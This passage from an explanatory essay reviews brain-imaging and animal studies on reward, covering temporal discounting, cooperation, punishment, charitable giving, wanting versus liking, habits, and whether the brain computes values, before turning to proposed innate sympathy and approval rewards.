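However, most people value an immediate voucher more than a delayed one, so the areas thought to produce impatience might respond to value rather than immediacy. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher scanned ten people choosing between $20 immediately and larger amounts delayed by up to six months, and fitted a discount curve to each person's choices. At a discount rate *k* of 0.01 per day, for example, $40 in thirty days is worth about $31, but at a *k* of 0.1 it is worth only $10. Activity in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex followed these individually calculated values, falling faster with delay in people who discounted more steeply. In a 2010 study, they found that this activity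 did not depend on whether an immediate reward was available.

This is good evidence against a separate system for valuing immediate rewards, but people may still need something besides a value signal to wait. Also in 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. Participants then chose immediate rewards more often, although their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. Apparently they valued the later rewards as much as before but were less able to choose them.

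In 2016 Alexander Soutschek and colleagues disrupted the temporoparietal junction, an area further back that helps people take another point of view. Participants became less willing to wait for money and less willing to share it, and they did worse on a test of perspective-taking. This fits Parfit's comparison of one's future self with another person. It shows that the two kinds of choice depend on a common ability, but not that a person's concern for her future self is the same as her concern for a stranger.

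### Scans of cooperation, punishment, giving and praise

James Rilling and colleagues (2002) scanned 36 women as they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected, while a lone defector got $3 and a lone cooperator nothing. The striatum and medial prefrontal areas were especially active after mutual cooperation, even though a lone defector earned more. When the women knew they were playing a computer, mutual cooperation did not produce the same response in the striatum. Rilling and colleagues suggested that the response reinforces cooperation and helps people resist the temptation to defect.

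The prediction error formula also allows an explanation based on self-interest. Suppose a player expects ten more rounds and ignores discounting. After mutual cooperation, she has $2 and can expect another $20 if it continues. After defecting alone, she has $3 but can expect only $10 more if her partner now defects for good. Mutual cooperation is therefore much better news for her, even if she cares only about money. The comparison with the computer counts against this explanation only if the women expected the computer to react to their choices as a person would.

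Dominique de Quervain and colleagues (2004) studied punishment by measuring brain blood flow in 14 men. Each could send money to a partner, and the experimenters quadrupled it. If the partner kept everything, the player could punish him. The caudate, part of the striatum, was more active when punishment would reduce the partner's money than when it was only symbolic or when chance had determined the partner's choice. Among the men who punished as much as possible when it was free, those with more caudate activity paid more to punish when it cost them money. De Quervain and colleagues took this as a sign that people expect satisfaction from punishing. But the caudate also helps connect actions with their results, and symbolic punishment had no monetary result.

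William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart (2007) gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them as money went from their accounts to a food bank. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could accept or refuse the others. The striatum responded when the food bank gained from a compulsory transfer. Women whose brains responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own gave nearly twice as often as the others when they had a choice. The response was stronger for voluntary transfers, which Harbaugh and colleagues attributed partly to warm glow. Part of the difference may arise because the women could refuse voluntary transfers they disliked.

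Keise Izuma and colleagues (2008) compared praise with money. Nineteen people won money in a card game and also read words that strangers had supposedly chosen to describe them. Parts of the striatum were more active for high winnings than for none, and also more active for high praise than for none. Each point in a brain scan covers many cells, so different cells could respond to praise and to money. Izuma and a colleague reanalysed the data in 2017 and found that praise and money also produced similar patterns of activity within parts of the striatum.

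Results like these support the suggestion that people find helping rewarding in itself, which Raihani and Bshary (2015) discuss in *Why humans might help strangers*. But the samples were small, which matters most for comparisons between individuals. With 19 participants, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

### From reward areas to reasons for acting

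Reverse inference means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain area. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack pointed out that the strength of such an inference depends on how often the area is active when the process is absent. A response in the striatum would be weak evidence of reward if most tasks produced one.

Activity in some brain areas is stronger evidence of reward than activity in others. In 2010, Dan Ariely and Gregory Berns used a database of published scans to estimate that activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, raises the probability that a task involves reward from 50 to 90 per cent. This means the activity is nine times as likely when a task involves reward as when it doesn't. If the initial probability were 10 per cent, the same activity would raise it to only 50 per cent.

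Even if we were certain that a woman's brain was processing a reward, we would not know whether she gave for the feeling or because she wanted the food bank to have the money. In the compulsory transfers, a woman whose striatum responded to the tax could not have paid it for the sake of that response, because she did not choose to pay. Her response suggests that the food bank's gain already mattered to her, although a hedonist can say that she merely enjoys hearing about it.

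None of these four experiments offered participants an easier way to get the feeling, as Batson's experiments did.

### Wanting and liking

Activity in a reward area is not a reliable sign of pleasure. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, as human babies do, and Berridge used such expressions to measure liking. When he and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in rats' striatums, the rats no longer sought food and would have starved without help, but they still reacted to sugar as if they liked it. In other experiments, electrical stimulation made rats eat more without making them appear to like the food more.

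Wanting can also change before an animal has any pleasure to learn from. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and the rats turned away from the lever. They then gave the rats drugs that depleted their bodies of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed towards it, although they had never enjoyed the salty water. Past reward cannot explain this attraction, so the learning claim cannot fully explain what animals do.

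Researchers still disagree about how far dopamine drives behaviour at the moment of acting. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* argues that dopamine's main role is in learning. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* reports evidence that dopamine may also affect how strongly an animal responds to a cue. Some of this evidence comes from stimulating dopamine cells at random during the cue.

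The separation of wanting from liking counts against any theory that people always pursue things in proportion to how much they enjoy them. It is less of a problem for psychological hedonism, which concerns the pleasure people expect rather than the pleasure they get. It also makes the scans harder to interpret. Berridge's group found small sites in the nucleus accumbens where opioid drugs increase liking, very close to others where they increase only wanting. A response there to a food bank's gain could therefore reflect wanting or liking.

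### Instincts, habits and plans

Neuroscientists commonly distinguish three kinds of control over behaviour. Innate responses include approaching food and withdrawing from pain. Habits are actions that past reward has linked to a situation. Goal-directed actions depend on what the person expects to happen and how much she wants it now.

Innate responses can prevent an animal from getting a reward. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in front of a food cup that moved away twice as fast as they approached it, and came towards them if they walked away. The chicks kept running after it and hardly learned to walk away.

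To distinguish habits from goal-directed actions, researchers make the reward worthless. For example, they train a rat to press a lever for sugar, then make it ill after it eats sugar. A moderately trained rat then presses less, even before it discovers that the lever still delivers sugar, but a rat trained for much longer often keeps pressing. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of long training in people, who kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues failed to produce the effect in five experiments, so people may not form this strict kind of habit as easily as rats do.

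We could test the traveller in a similar way by telling her, just before she pays, that the bill already includes a generous tip. If she wants the waiter to be decently paid, she should leave less. If she leaves the usual tip anyway, she is probably acting from habit. By this test, most of the cooperation in Reuben and Suetens's experiment was goal-directed, because players stopped cooperating when they knew a round was the last.

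The three kinds of control can also operate together. A man may jump up by instinct when a child falls, comfort her as he usually comforts his own children, and then work out whom to telephone. Even if reward shaped each kind of control, the resulting behaviour need not maximise any one quantity, because the three can prompt different acts and none of them always determines what a person does.

### Whether the brain computes values

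In 2021 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv questioned whether the brain usually computes values, meaning numbers on a common scale that let a person compare an apple with a holiday. They argued that people can often choose without such numbers, for example by comparing the options on their most important feature. Animals can also learn directly what to do in a situation, without learning how much each action is worth. The simulated players of Ezaki and colleagues learned this way.

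Hayden and Niv also argued that brain activity that correlates with value may reflect something else. People pay more attention to a better offer, become more excited about it and prepare more readily to accept it, and any of these responses could explain Kable and Glimcher's results. Researchers also estimate the values in such studies from people's choices, so the activity may reflect whatever process produced the choices, even if that process did not compare values.

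Defenders of neural values reply with experiments that change brain activity. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues applied a weak current to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while monkeys considered offers of different juices. The current shifted their choices as if it had increased the value of the juice on offer. In another experiment, mice chose between actions that earned only stimulation of their dopamine cells, paired with a sound (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*). These rewards were enough to produce activity in the striatum that matched the actions' estimated values.

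These experiments make it harder to treat value signals as a side effect of attention or excitement. But the animals chose repeatedly among a few familiar options, so the results do not show that the brain values a promise to a friend on the same scale as juice. If Hayden and Niv are right, the representation claim could still be true, but maximisation would describe people's choices without being the process that produces them.

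### What people would have to find rewarding from birth

The prediction error formula does not determine what counts as *r*. For juice, the brain can use signals of taste and thirst, but no sense organ detects approval or fairness. People may learn to value approval because it comes with food and comfort in childhood, just as the monkey learned to value the light. If so, approval should gradually lose its appeal for an adult who gets nothing else from it.

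Another possibility is that approval is innately rewarding. Newborns do not understand opinions, so the reward would have to start with simpler signs, such as a smile or a warm voice, and later extend to a letter of thanks or the thought that somebody would be pleased.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, has proposed two innate rewards of this kind, most fully in essays published in 2025. Under his "sympathy reward", thinking of a friend's pleasure is rewarding and thinking of the friend's pain is unpleasant. The effect reverses for an enemy, which would help to explain revenge. Under his "approval reward", thinking that somebody feels good about us is rewarding and thinking that they feel bad about us is unpleasant. If the traveller imagines the waiter finding her coins, the sympathy reward would come from thinking of his pleasure, and the approval reward from thinking of his gratitude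 to her. Byrnes suggests that circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, produce these rewards.

This is a hypothesis, and nobody has identified such circuits in people. The scans by Harbaugh and Izuma fit it, but all the participants were adults, who could have learned to care about food banks and reputations. A 2025 mouse study by Ding Liu and colleagues offers some indirect support. They found cells in the hypothalamus that become active when a mouse is alone and drive it to seek company, much as hunger drives it to seek food. But a need for company is much simpler than a wish for approval, and mice may have only the first.

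In 2010 Tricomi and colleagues scanned pairs of men after giving one man in each pair a large bonus. In the men with the bonus, the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex responded more to further payments to the other man than to payments to themselves. In the men without it, the reverse was true. An innate dislike of inequality could explain this, but the richer men might also have felt sorry for their partners or worried about what their partners thought of them. Sympathy and approval might then be enough to explain why people share, without a separate reward for fairness.

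Experimenters could separate Byrnes's two rewards by asking people to choose which of two gifts to give a stranger. The first would benefit the stranger, who would never learn that anybody gave it. The second would never reach the stranger, who would mistakenly thank the giver for it anyway. A person moved by sympathy should prefer the first, and one moved only by approval should prefer the second. To find out whether the preference is innate, experimenters would also have to test children too young to have learned what gratitude usually brings.
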